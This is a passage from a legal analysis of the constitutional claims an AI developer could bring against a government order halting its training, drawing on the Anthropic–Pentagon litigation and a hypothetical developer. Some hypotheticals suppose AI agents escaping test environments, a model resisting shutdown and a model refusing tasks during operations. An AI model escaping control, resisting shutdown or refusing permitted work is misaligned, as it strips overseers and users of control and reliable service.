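The sovereign acts doctrine has limits. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress then abolished that treatment, and many of the banks collapsed. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable. Three of the seven justices in the majority doubted that a law counts as public and general if it largely serves to free the government from its own promises. A general halt order would probably qualify, since it would affect private contracts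 as much as the government's own. An order naming one company might not, especially if the company was a federal contractor that officials wanted to drop.

The Constitution's Contract Clause begins "No State shall," so it does not bind Congress. A developer that objects to a federal halt because it upsets existing contracts has to rely on due process, and courts uphold most economic laws against due process challenges if they are a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim.

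If Florida's legislature banned training, the developer could challenge the law under the Contract Clause. Under *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), a court would ask whether the law substantially impaired the contract and, if so, whether it was an appropriate and reasonable way to serve an important public purpose. The state would have a good chance of winning, because the Supreme Court said in *Exxon v. Eagerton* (1983) that a general rule of conduct does not violate the clause merely because it affects some contracts. A training ban would leave the promise to pay rent in force and only make the rented chips less useful. The clause also applies to legislation, not ordinary court rulings, so it would do little against the injunctions that Florida's attorney general and the four nonprofits want.

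### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Customers can lose access to a model without having a contract with the government or control over the dispute. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, was in that position after the June 2026 letter because it depended on Fable 5, which Anthropic had switched off for everyone. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada.

Legion sued the federal government, not Anthropic, in Washington on June 23. It claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and argued that the order exceeded what Congress had authorised under export control and emergency powers law. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and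 planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. The company said that each day it lost ground that it could not recover. It described the harm in its complaint as "immediate, irreparable and existential", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*.

Challenging the government's authority made more sense than seeking compensation. The government had not taken over Legion's licence or used Fable 5 in Legion's place, so *Omnia* would have been a serious obstacle to a compensation claim. Suing Anthropic for breach of contract might have been no easier, since software companies' terms often let them suspend a service to comply with the law.

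The court never ruled on these arguments. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims by July 7 (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). A customer of the example developer would lose less under a general order, because it would keep the models it already uses. Its claim would be about a better model that had not yet been trained, and it would have no contract right to lose unless the developer had promised to deliver one by a certain date.

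## Whether a company must be heard before its training is stopped

A developer that cannot get compensation for a halt may still be entitled to a hearing. In a procedural due process claim, it would argue that officials had to explain the halt and let it respond, normally before the order took effect. Courts ask whether the order takes away liberty or property, whether it targets particular companies or applies generally, how extensive the hearing must be, and whether it can be held after the order takes effect.

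### Liberty or property

A property owner can be entitled to a hearing over a much smaller loss than compensation would require. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), a man suing Brian Doehr over an alleged assault had a judge attach Doehr's home, placing a legal claim on it, before Doehr was notified. Doehr could still live there but would have had trouble selling or mortgaging it. The Supreme Court held that even this partial, temporary loss of property required due process. A developer that keeps its chips but is barred from training on them has probably lost at least as much.

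A company may also have a liberty interest at stake if the government damages its reputation while taking away a legal right, a combination lawyers call "stigma-plus". An order that publicly calls one developer dangerous and forbids it to train would probably qualify.

Suppliers and customers have a weaker claim to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government decided that a nursing home no longer qualified for public funding, and residents who would have to move asked for a hearing. The Court said they had no right to one, because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. An order against a developer would likewise harm a cloud provider, or a customer like Legion LegalTech, only indirectly. If officials seized the cloud provider's chips, it would have a claim of its own.

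### One company or a whole industry

Two disputes over property taxes in Denver set the rule on who gets a hearing. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the cost to the owners of the land along it. The owners could object in writing, but the council approved the charges without holding a hearing. The Supreme Court held that each owner had a right to argue against the charge and, if necessary, to offer some proof.

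In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), state officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. A property owner objected that it had not been heard first, and lost. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, giving each of them a direct voice is impracticable, and that their protection is their power over the people who make the rule. He distinguished *Londoner* as a case about a small number of owners, each affected on individual grounds.

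An order that names one company is like the paving charge, because it depends on facts about that company. A general order is like the 40% increase, so developers would have no constitutional right to individual hearings before the government adopted it. They could lobby Congress or, if an agency wrote the rule, usually comment on a draft. The right to comment comes from a statute, which lets agencies skip that step for good cause.

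In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), the Supreme Court drew the line between making policy and deciding disputed facts in particular cases, not at a certain number of companies. That distinction would still apply if the developers argued that only five or six companies train at that scale, which is hardly more than a few. A general order could still lead to individual hearings later, because disputes could arise about one company's facts. For example, officials might accuse a developer of exceeding the computation threshold, and the developer might say they counted chips that were only serving customers.

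The injunctions that Florida's attorney general and the four nonprofits want raise little concern about a prior hearing, because the companies can argue against them before a judge decides.

### The three Mathews factors

How much of a hearing a company gets depends on a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency told George Eldridge that it had tentatively decided he was no longer disabled. It gave its reasons and let him reply in writing, and then his federal benefits stopped. He could have a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to two, that this was enough. It weighed:

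1. how much the person stands to lose,
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much more procedure would reduce that risk,
3. the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra procedure.

In Mathews v. Eldridge, it helped the government that most disability benefit cases were decided on doctors' reports, which are easy to assess on paper, and that Eldridge would receive back pay if he won. Much of the evidence about a training run is also technical and written. But a developer that wins its hearing six months after being ordered to stop cannot recover the lost time.

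### When the hearing can come afterwards

The government must normally hold a hearing before it acts, except in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had gone bad and demanded them for destruction. The company refused, so the city stopped deliveries to and from the warehouse. The Supreme Court ruled that the city did not need to hold a hearing before destroying the poultry, because the owner could sue afterwards and recover damages if the poultry was sound. Officials today have much broader immunity from such suits, so an AI developer could not count on recovering damages.

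*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) dealt with orders more like a training halt. A 1977 law told federal inspectors to stop work at a surface mine immediately if a violation endangered the public or was likely to cause significant, imminent environmental harm. The mine operator could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. The operator could also have an informal hearing near the mine within 30 days, or the order would lapse. The Supreme Court upheld this procedure because the law set fairly specific standards and the hearing came soon after the order. It rejected a trial judge's view that the inspectors had too much discretion, though it accepted that they would sometimes make mistakes.

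The mine inspectors in *Hodel* had seen the site and found that it broke an existing rule, but officials halting a training run may be relying on a forecast. *Hodel* therefore helps the government most when something has already gone wrong, for example when an agent has escaped from its training environment and the developer has not fixed the flaw that let it escape.

The government can also act before holding a hearing if a warning would defeat the purpose. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico seize a yacht without notice, partly because the owner could have sailed it away. But in *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the Court held that the government should have given the owner a hearing before seizing his house in Hawaii over a drug offence more than four years old. The house could not be moved, and the government could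 have prevented its sale with a narrower order.

A data centre is hard to move, like the house, but weights are at least as easy to move as the yacht. If the government worried that a developer would copy its weights abroad once warned, it could forbid copying them while it held the hearing. If it feared that the developer would rush to finish the training run, a temporary pause would make more sense.

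### Ralls and secret evidence

Officials might say they cannot explain a halt because their evidence is secret. The leading case on this argument is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used. CFIUS, a government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, restricted the projects, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell them. Ralls had met officials and sent them written arguments, but they had not told it what evidence it had to answer.

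The court held that the government had to give Ralls notice of the decision, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence, but did not have to show Ralls classified material. The court also rejected the government's argument that Ralls gave up its rights by buying the projects before the committee approved the deal.

If nearly all the evidence is classified, a right to see the rest may be of little use. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that the government should have considered giving an Oregon charity an unclassified summary, or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the classified material. The charity still lost on that point because the judges thought the mistake had not changed the outcome. These measures would be easier with a large AI developer. Anthropic, for example, obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months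 of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best recent evidence on whether an AI company is owed a hearing comes from Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Defense Department (which the government now calls the Department of War). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the department always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

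That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, from December until early March.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act against it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media, writing "This decision is final" and telling military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

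Michael signed a four-page memorandum only later, on March 2, and Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes on March 3. Anthropic received the notices on March 4 and had thirty days to appeal the designation that it later challenged in California. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic had already sued by March 19, when the department first disclosed its factual reasons, according to Anthropic's later petition, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes.

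The company had to sue twice because each statute sends challenges to a different court. It filed both suits on March 9. The California suit concerned 10 U.S.C. 3252, the president's order and Hegseth's post. The D.C. Circuit suit concerned 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing of technology.

### Judge Lin: hearing first

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the California measures on March 26. In the opinion reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she wrote that Anthropic had received no notice or opportunity to respond, and that this likely violated due process.

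On August 27 she made a final ruling for Anthropic. She found a liberty interest under the stigma-plus doctrine, because the government had in effect called the company an adversary and had taken away its right to compete for federal work. The department pointed to Anthropic's growing revenue as a sign that there was no real stigma, but she gave this little weight because most of the growth it cited came after she had suspended the measures. She did not decide whether Anthropic had also lost property.

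She then applied the *Mathews* factors and thought the risk of a mistake was high, because the department had already made one. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot reach a model once the department has deployed it. Anthropic could easily have explained this if anyone had asked.

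In court, the department relied instead on the danger that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin answered that the danger was not urgent, because the department tests each new version and decides when to deploy it. Secrecy was not a reason to skip a hearing either, because the department had put its entire record on the public docket.

For the rule, she relied mainly on D.C. Circuit decisions, including *Ralls* and *Hesai* (2026). The court had decided *Hesai*, which concerned a firm that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company", nine days earlier. Under this rule, the government must notify the company, disclose the unclassified material and accept at least a written reply before it acts, unless it shows a particular need for speed.

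### The D.C. Circuit: hearing afterwards

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote that the due process claim failed because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given the company a fair chance to contest them. According to National Law Review's summary of the ruling, a hearing afterwards was enough because the department had a legitimate need to act quickly.

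The majority accepted that need because Claude might refuse a task in a crisis. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models had blocked government users' requests more than once, and a disagreement had also arisen over whether the usage policy allowed a particular overseas operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations.

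Judge Henderson, who wrote the *Ralls* opinion twelve years earlier, dissented. According to MeriTalk, she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion because Congress had been worried about threats like foreign sabotage, not an American company's open safety restrictions.

### Why the courts disagreed

The statutes partly explain the difference between the two rulings. Section 4713 requires the department to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but allows a temporary delay if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The supplier must then be heard as soon as practicable. The D.C. Circuit was therefore reviewing a procedure with an emergency exception and a later hearing, similar to the one in *Hodel*. Section 3252 requires internal consultation, a written finding and notice to Congress, but no hearing for the company. Lin also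 had to consider the president's order and Hegseth's post, which provided no government hearing at any stage and applied well beyond military contracts.

But as Lin pointed out, complying with a statute does not satisfy the Constitution, and the Due Process Clause is the same in both cities. The larger disagreement was over whether there was an emergency and how much proof the department had to give. Anthropic complains in its petition that Hegseth declared urgency in "a single conclusory sentence" and that the majority treated the missing notice as harmless error.

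Lin's position seems stronger on the facts. The department let itself keep using Claude for up to six months and was still negotiating on March 4. It could reply that replacing software safely takes time and that new projects should not start relying on a doubtful supplier. That is a fair reason to stop new purchases, but allowing a week for a written answer would hardly have interfered with stopping them.

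Lin's opinion also gives a different account of the two incidents that worried the D.C. Circuit. One set of refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection to the overseas operation. A short exchange of documents before the designation might well have settled both points.

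(The courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its speech.)

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On due process, it argued that it had received less protection than groups the government lists as foreign terrorists, which have a right to notice under earlier decisions. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later. They said the department had made its decision before finding reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

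*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. The court's judges may disagree, since the three members of the D.C. Circuit panel described the use of shortened procedures as a novel and difficult question when they refused in April to suspend the exclusion.

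No decision on the request had appeared in public reports by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the September ruling and Lin's permanent injunction against the other designation both stand.

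### Weighing a named-company order

Both rulings concerned the Pentagon's choice of what to buy, not an order to stop a company's own work. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit majority calling the dispute essentially "contractual." A developer under a halt order loses the use of its own chips, so it has a better argument for a hearing than a supplier that loses a customer. But a dangerous training run might give the government a much stronger reason to act quickly than a disagreement over contract terms.

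**The developer's loss.** Suppose an order stops only the example developer, which pays $3 billion a year to rent computing capacity for training. Leaving that capacity idle costs about $8.2 million a day, so a ten-day pause costs about $82 million and a year costs the full $3 billion. Most of the $2 billion already spent on the unfinished run is safe during a short pause, but a long one puts much more of it at risk. The developer could bear a mistaken pause of ten days but might not be able to bear a mistaken halt of a year.

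A hearing is most likely to prevent a mistake when the dispute is about specific facts, such as whether an agent really escaped or how much computation a run has used. The developer knows its own systems far better than officials do, and would catch mistakes like the Pentagon's error about access to deployed models. A hearing helps less with a broad forecast, such as whether more capable models will resist human control, because the developer's experts and the government's may simply disagree, and courts usually defer to the government on such predictions. The developer also has a strong financial reason to play down a danger.

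**The danger of delay.** Whether to stop a training run before a hearing depends on the extra danger during the days the hearing would take. If officials are wrong one time in five and a hearing would always reveal it, stopping the run first and holding the hearing ten days later costs the developer about $16 million on average in needless delay. If the feared accident would do $10 billion of damage, stopping first is worth it when the chance of that accident within the ten days exceeds about one in 600.

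Judges do not do this calculation, and nobody could estimate the last number with much confidence. But it shows why a claim of emergency has to be about the near future. If the run will take another five months and only the finished model would be dangerous, ten more days of training add very little risk. Holding a hearing for a single company is also a trivial burden.

### A procedure that would probably be enough

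Courts do not prescribe exact timetables, but the mine law and *Ralls* suggest something like this for a named-company order:

| | Ordinary case | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops | After a decision | At once, with time to save the weights |
| Notice | In writing, with the legal basis and the specific danger | The same, on the day of the order |
| Evidence | Unclassified material, and a summary of the rest if possible, with the notice | The same, within a day or two |
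| Developer's reply | In writing within about ten days, and a meeting | Request for temporary relief, with an answer in five days |
| Full hearing | Within 30 days of the decision | Within 30 days, or the order lapses |

An official who did not propose the halt should run the full hearing. Most of the technical argument could be made in writing, as in *Mathews*. But if the dispute depends on whether a witness is credible, such as an employee who says the company secretly continued training, the company would have a good case for questioning that witness.

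To use the emergency procedure, officials should have to explain in writing what they expect to happen, how soon, and why a narrower step would not prevent it. A court following Lin would require this explanation. A court following the D.C. Circuit might accept less, but the full court may soon reconsider that ruling, so the government would be unwise to rely on it. The government would also need to give fresh notice if it extended the order, because the danger may have changed by then and the developer would need to know the new reasons to respond to them.

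### The notice in the June letter

The Commerce Department's letter of June 12 only partly met this standard. It stated what Anthropic could no longer do but not why, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence.

The department could first argue that Anthropic had no protected interest, because the Supreme Court said in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That argument is serious for sales abroad, but much weaker for a restriction that covered Anthropic's employees inside the United States and led the company to switch off both models for its American customers.

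Acting before a hearing may have been defensible if officials really believed that a China-linked group had access to a model with strong hacking abilities, since a week's notice could have done harm. But that would excuse only the lack of a hearing beforehand. The talks that began at once might count as a later hearing, but Ralls had meetings too, and they were not enough because the company did not know what evidence to answer. The September ruling for the Pentagon does not help the department much either, because the judges relied on Anthropic having promptly received the reasons.

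If the department sent a similar letter to stop a training run, the developer would probably have a good due process claim unless the department provided written reasons and the unclassified evidence within days.

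## Claims that an order retaliates against a company, singles it out or is too vague

The written reasons for a halt may give a developer grounds to challenge it beyond procedure. They could show that officials chose the developer because it had criticised them, or they could be too vague for the developer to tell what it may still do. The developer can bring either claim even if a court decides that training is not speech.

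### Retaliation for criticism

A chief executive's article about AI policy is protected speech, whatever the status of the company's training runs. To win a retaliation claim, the company has to prove that:

1. it said something the First Amendment protects,
2. the government took seriously harmful action against it,
3. the speech caused that action.

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used a slightly different version of the test in August, when she ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Her second element requires the action to be harsh enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking. Her third requires only that the speech be a substantial motive for the action. The government can then still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

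Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the Pentagon had harmed the company, but they disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted.

Lin relied heavily on what officials wrote. Hegseth attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in a post published before the formal process began. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's increasingly hostile conduct in the press. The punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal. The same limits on using Claude had applied for two years, but nobody in the record had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute.

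The D.C. Circuit majority drew the opposite conclusion from the same timeline, in a passage that Reason reprints. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and in January Amodei had published a long article calling for limits on AI weapons. The department kept negotiating and acted only when Anthropic finally refused the contract term. Judge Katsas thought that heated posts seldom help a court decide whether an official acted lawfully. He also noted that Hegseth's post complained about access to the models.

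The timeline is good evidence that the department had tolerated Anthropic's general advocacy. It is weaker evidence against Lin's narrower theory that officials punished Anthropic for taking this dispute public. Amodei refused the term and criticised the government in the same statement, so the dates don't show which of the two officials were reacting to. Michael's memorandum gives some support to both motives, because he listed the contract terms as well as the press coverage. If the motives were mixed, the result depends largely on who has to prove whether officials would have acted the same way without the public criticism. Lin put that burden on the government, but the majority had no need to because it found no causal connection.

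One of Lin's inferences is doubtful. The department told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said, and she took this as a concession that signing would not have spared the company. But on February 24 Hegseth had offered to spare Anthropic if it signed.

Lin was also reviewing Hegseth's order to military contractors, which covered even business unrelated to defence. A disagreement over contract terms can hardly explain that order. Calvert (2026) pointed out in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* that the government could simply have ended the contract. In its pending request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the majority ignored "straightforward evidence" of retaliation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

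### A halt order against a critic

If the government halted a critic's training, it could not use Katsas's explanation, because it would be regulating the company rather than buying from it. That difference would probably also help the developer because courts give the government more leeway to respond to speech by its own employees and contractors, and Lin held that this leeway does not extend to the use of sovereign power.

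The government would say instead that it acted because of a danger. Suppose the example developer's chief executive publishes an article attacking the administration's AI policy, and a week later an order stops the company's training. The developer will probably lose if officials had already spent a month investigating an agent's escape from the company's test environment and the order cites only that escape. It has a good case if two rivals had similar escapes but were allowed to keep training, and the official who signed the order had complained about the article.

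A retaliation claim depends partly on where the hostile words appear. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit rejected a retaliation claim over an executive order, although talking points issued with it contained hostile remarks. The order had a genuine basis in national security, and the judges concluded that the president would have issued it anyway. Lin distinguished that case because the measures against Anthropic themselves contained the hostile language.

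Retaliation claims are complicated by the fact that developers often publish evidence about the dangers of their own models. The First Amendment does not stop officials from using speech as evidence, as the Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993). If a developer reports that its model resisted being shut down, officials may cite the report as a reason to halt training, but they may not halt training because the report embarrassed them. A judge could have real trouble telling which motive was behind an order, and a cautious developer might respond by publishing less.

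A retaliation claim against a general order is weak because the order applies to the government's critics and supporters alike. If Congress passed the order, the developer would also have to address *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court refused to strike down an otherwise valid law over the alleged motives of members of Congress.

### When Congress names the company

The Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing bills of attainder. In England, a bill of attainder was an act of Parliament that sentenced a named person to death without a trial. American courts also apply the ban to lesser punishments, such as confiscating property or excluding someone from a profession. The ban keeps legislatures from doing the work of courts, so it applies to statutes. A letter from the Commerce Secretary is not a bill of attainder, even if it is unfair, so a company that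 receives such a letter has to rely on other claims.

A law is a bill of attainder if it singles out a person or group and punishes them. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), Judge Tatel set out three questions for telling a punishment from an ordinary burden. Judges ask whether the law resembles past punishments, whether it reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment, and whether the legislative record shows that Congress meant to punish. The second question usually matters most. To count as punishment under it, the burden must be so excessive that the stated purpose is no longer believable; a poor fit between the two is not enough. The government's case is stronger if the law expires, includes procedural safeguards or lets the company escape the burden by fixing the problem, and weaker if Congress has burdened one company and left similar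 ones alone.

Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, sold antivirus software, which needs broad access to the computers it protects. Congress feared that Russian intelligence could exploit that access, and in 2017 it banned federal agencies from using the company's products. The government conceded that the law singled Kaspersky out. The D.C. Circuit still rejected Kaspersky's challenge, because the law protected federal computers and did not punish the company, which lost the federal government as a customer but could still sell to everyone else.

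The same court also rejected an attainder claim when it ruled against TikTok in December 2024. The law named the company, but the judges saw its purpose as protective, and ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling TikTok.

If Congress forbade the example developer, by name, to train for twelve months, the law would be harsher than the Kaspersky law, because it would stop the company's own work instead of the government's purchases. The developer's best precedent would be *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002). After a leak shut down a nuclear plant north of New York City, the state legislature declared that the plant's owner had failed to take reasonable care, and barred it from charging customers for the cost of the shutdown. A federal appeals court held that the ban on attainder protects corporations and struck the law down. The D.C. Circuit has only assumed that it does. If Congress declared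 that the developer had recklessly let an agent escape and must bear the consequences, the law would look rather similar.

Congress could avoid most of this risk by drafting the law to address future danger. Courts have upheld some heavy restrictions on named companies. In *SBC Communications v. FCC* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed Congress to bar the regional telephone companies from long-distance service in their own regions until they met certain conditions. The government could defend a halt that ends when the developer fixes the flaw on similar grounds. A general law with a computation threshold should be safe even if only five companies exceed it, because any of them can escape it by training smaller models.

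### The "class of one" claim

A company that a department singles out can argue that it did not receive equal treatment. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees equal protection from the states, and courts apply the same guarantee to the federal government through the Fifth Amendment's due process clause. The guarantee mostly protects groups, for example against racial discrimination.

In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed a single person to bring an equal protection claim. Grace Olech wanted her house connected to the village water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for access, though it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. A "class of one" has to show that officials intentionally treated it differently from others in a similar position and had no rational basis for doing so.

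The example developer could point to a rival that had the same kind of escape and kept training. But the two companies have to be alike in every way that matters, and officials could answer that the developer had a larger run or took longer to report the escape. Either difference would probably be enough to defeat the claim. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Supreme Court also made the claim harder to use against decisions that depend on individual judgment. It compared them to the decisions of a police officer who cannot stop every speeding driver and doesn't have to explain why one got a ticket and another did not.

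Anthropic would have had this difficulty with the June 2026 letter. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had also restricted OpenAI by the end of that month.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it highly unlikely that a court would strike down the refusal of an AI licence on this ground. They still advise regulators to record each developer's failures to comply, so that they can explain why they refused some licences and not others. The paper is mainly about approval schemes, in which a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model, and the regulator reviews its application against a standard. An official who stops a training run overnight may have neither an application nor a standard, so the paper's conclusion applies less well to a sudden halt.

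### What counts as training a frontier model?

A law violates due process if it gives people no fair warning of what it forbids, or leaves officials free to enforce it however they like. An order against "training a frontier model" raises the problem at once, since "frontier" just means close to the most capable models of the day. A computation threshold is clearer, but developers make models in several ways that don't fit neatly under it:

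- **Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model, often on a small amount of specialised data.
- In **reinforcement learning**, a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights according to how well it did. Much of the computation may go into producing the attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering customers.
- Distillation trains one model on another's answers.
- A developer can also split a run, stopping below the threshold and starting a second run from the saved weights.

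Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, meaning individual arithmetic steps. The order could apply it to each training run or to all the computation used to produce a model's weights.

| What the developer does | Limit on each run | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a model that took 1.5 × 10^26, using another 10^22 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Trains a model with 7 × 10^25, then spends 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, four-fifths of it on attempts | Unclear: one run or two? | Forbidden at 1.2 × 10^26 if attempts count, allowed at 8 × 10^25 if not |
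| Spends 2 × 10^25 distilling a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 | Allowed | Unclear: does the first model's computation count? |
| Splits a run into two parts of 7 × 10^25 | Unclear | Forbidden |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) adds up the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Using a total settles how to count a run split into parts, though a developer could still argue about whether distillation counts. A total also covers trivial changes to existing models, which a government may not want to stop, but that makes the rule broad rather than vague.

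A few unclear cases are seldom enough to defeat a law. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court said that someone whose conduct a law clearly forbids cannot complain that it is vague for others. If the example developer's unfinished run is a new model at five times the threshold, the developer cannot rely on the order being unclear about distillation. Courts apply a more lenient vagueness test to economic rules, because businesses can plan ahead and ask the regulator what a rule means, but they are stricter when the penalties are criminal. An office that answered developers' questions within a few days would remove much of the problem.

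Judge Bernal took a similar approach when xAI challenged California's law on training data. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reprints his reasons. xAI objected that the law did not define "dataset", but Bernal noted that the company had used the word throughout its own complaint and did not claim that people in the industry found it ambiguous. xAI also asked how the law would apply to systems licensed from others. Bernal declined to decide that because xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems. He also left open what "training" and "development" cover, which matters for an order halting training. The law refers to data used in "training" in one place and in "development" in another, and he wanted evidence of how the industry uses those terms before deciding.

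Limits on what a model can do are much more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge. The four nonprofits that sued in November want to stop each company from developing anything more capable than its current best model. Unless the order names a test, nobody can say whether a model that is better at programming but worse at translation is more capable. Even with a test, the developer might learn that it had broken the order only after finishing the training, whereas it can estimate computation before it starts. The eight states want OpenAI to ensure its self-improving models are "aligned with human values", a phrase that is even vaguer.

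### A halt with no good reason

The developer might argue that the government has no good enough reason for the order, even if the order is clear, procedurally fair and free of malice. This is called a substantive due process claim, and it was once a powerful one for businesses. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. The Court abandoned that approach in 1937, when it upheld a minimum wage for women in Washington state.

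Since then an economic rule has needed only a rational basis, which means a legitimate aim and some plausible connection between the aim and the rule. The aim does not have to be the one the legislature had in mind. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. It accepted that the law might be wasteful, but said weighing its advantages and disadvantages was the legislature's job.

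A court would almost certainly reject the developer's best argument, though it would be a serious one in Congress. The argument is that a halt is pointless because foreign laboratories will carry on and the developer's own powerful models will stay on sale. But Congress could rationally think that a year's delay gives researchers time to make models safer, and it is allowed to address only part of a problem. When an individual official acts, rather than a legislature, courts often ask whether the conduct "shocks the conscience", which is even harder to prove.

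Rules that burden a fundamental right need a much stronger reason. The Supreme Court often looks to American history and tradition for rights that the Constitution does not mention, and Mark and Scher find no right to technological innovation there. They conclude that AI rules will not raise a serious substantive due process issue. The difference between an approval scheme and a sudden halt matters less here, because both are economic rules and need only a rational basis.

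*Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) left a little more room for challenges to retroactive laws. In 1992 Congress made companies that had once employed coal miners pay for retired miners' health care. Eastern had moved its coal business into a subsidiary in 1965 and later sold it, but the law made it responsible for more than 1,000 retirees, at an estimated cost of $50 million to $100 million. Five justices held that Congress could not make Eastern pay, but they disagreed about why. Four called the law a taking. Justice Kennedy disagreed because it took no particular piece of property, but he thought it was so retroactive that it violated due process. The four dissenters agreed that due process was the right test but thought the law passed.

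Lower courts have seldom applied *Eastern Enterprises* to anything less extreme, because no majority of the justices agreed on a reason for the result. The case is a poor match for a halt order, which forbids future training. The order makes the $2 billion already spent on the unfinished run less valuable, but the Supreme Court said in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets expectations based on earlier law.

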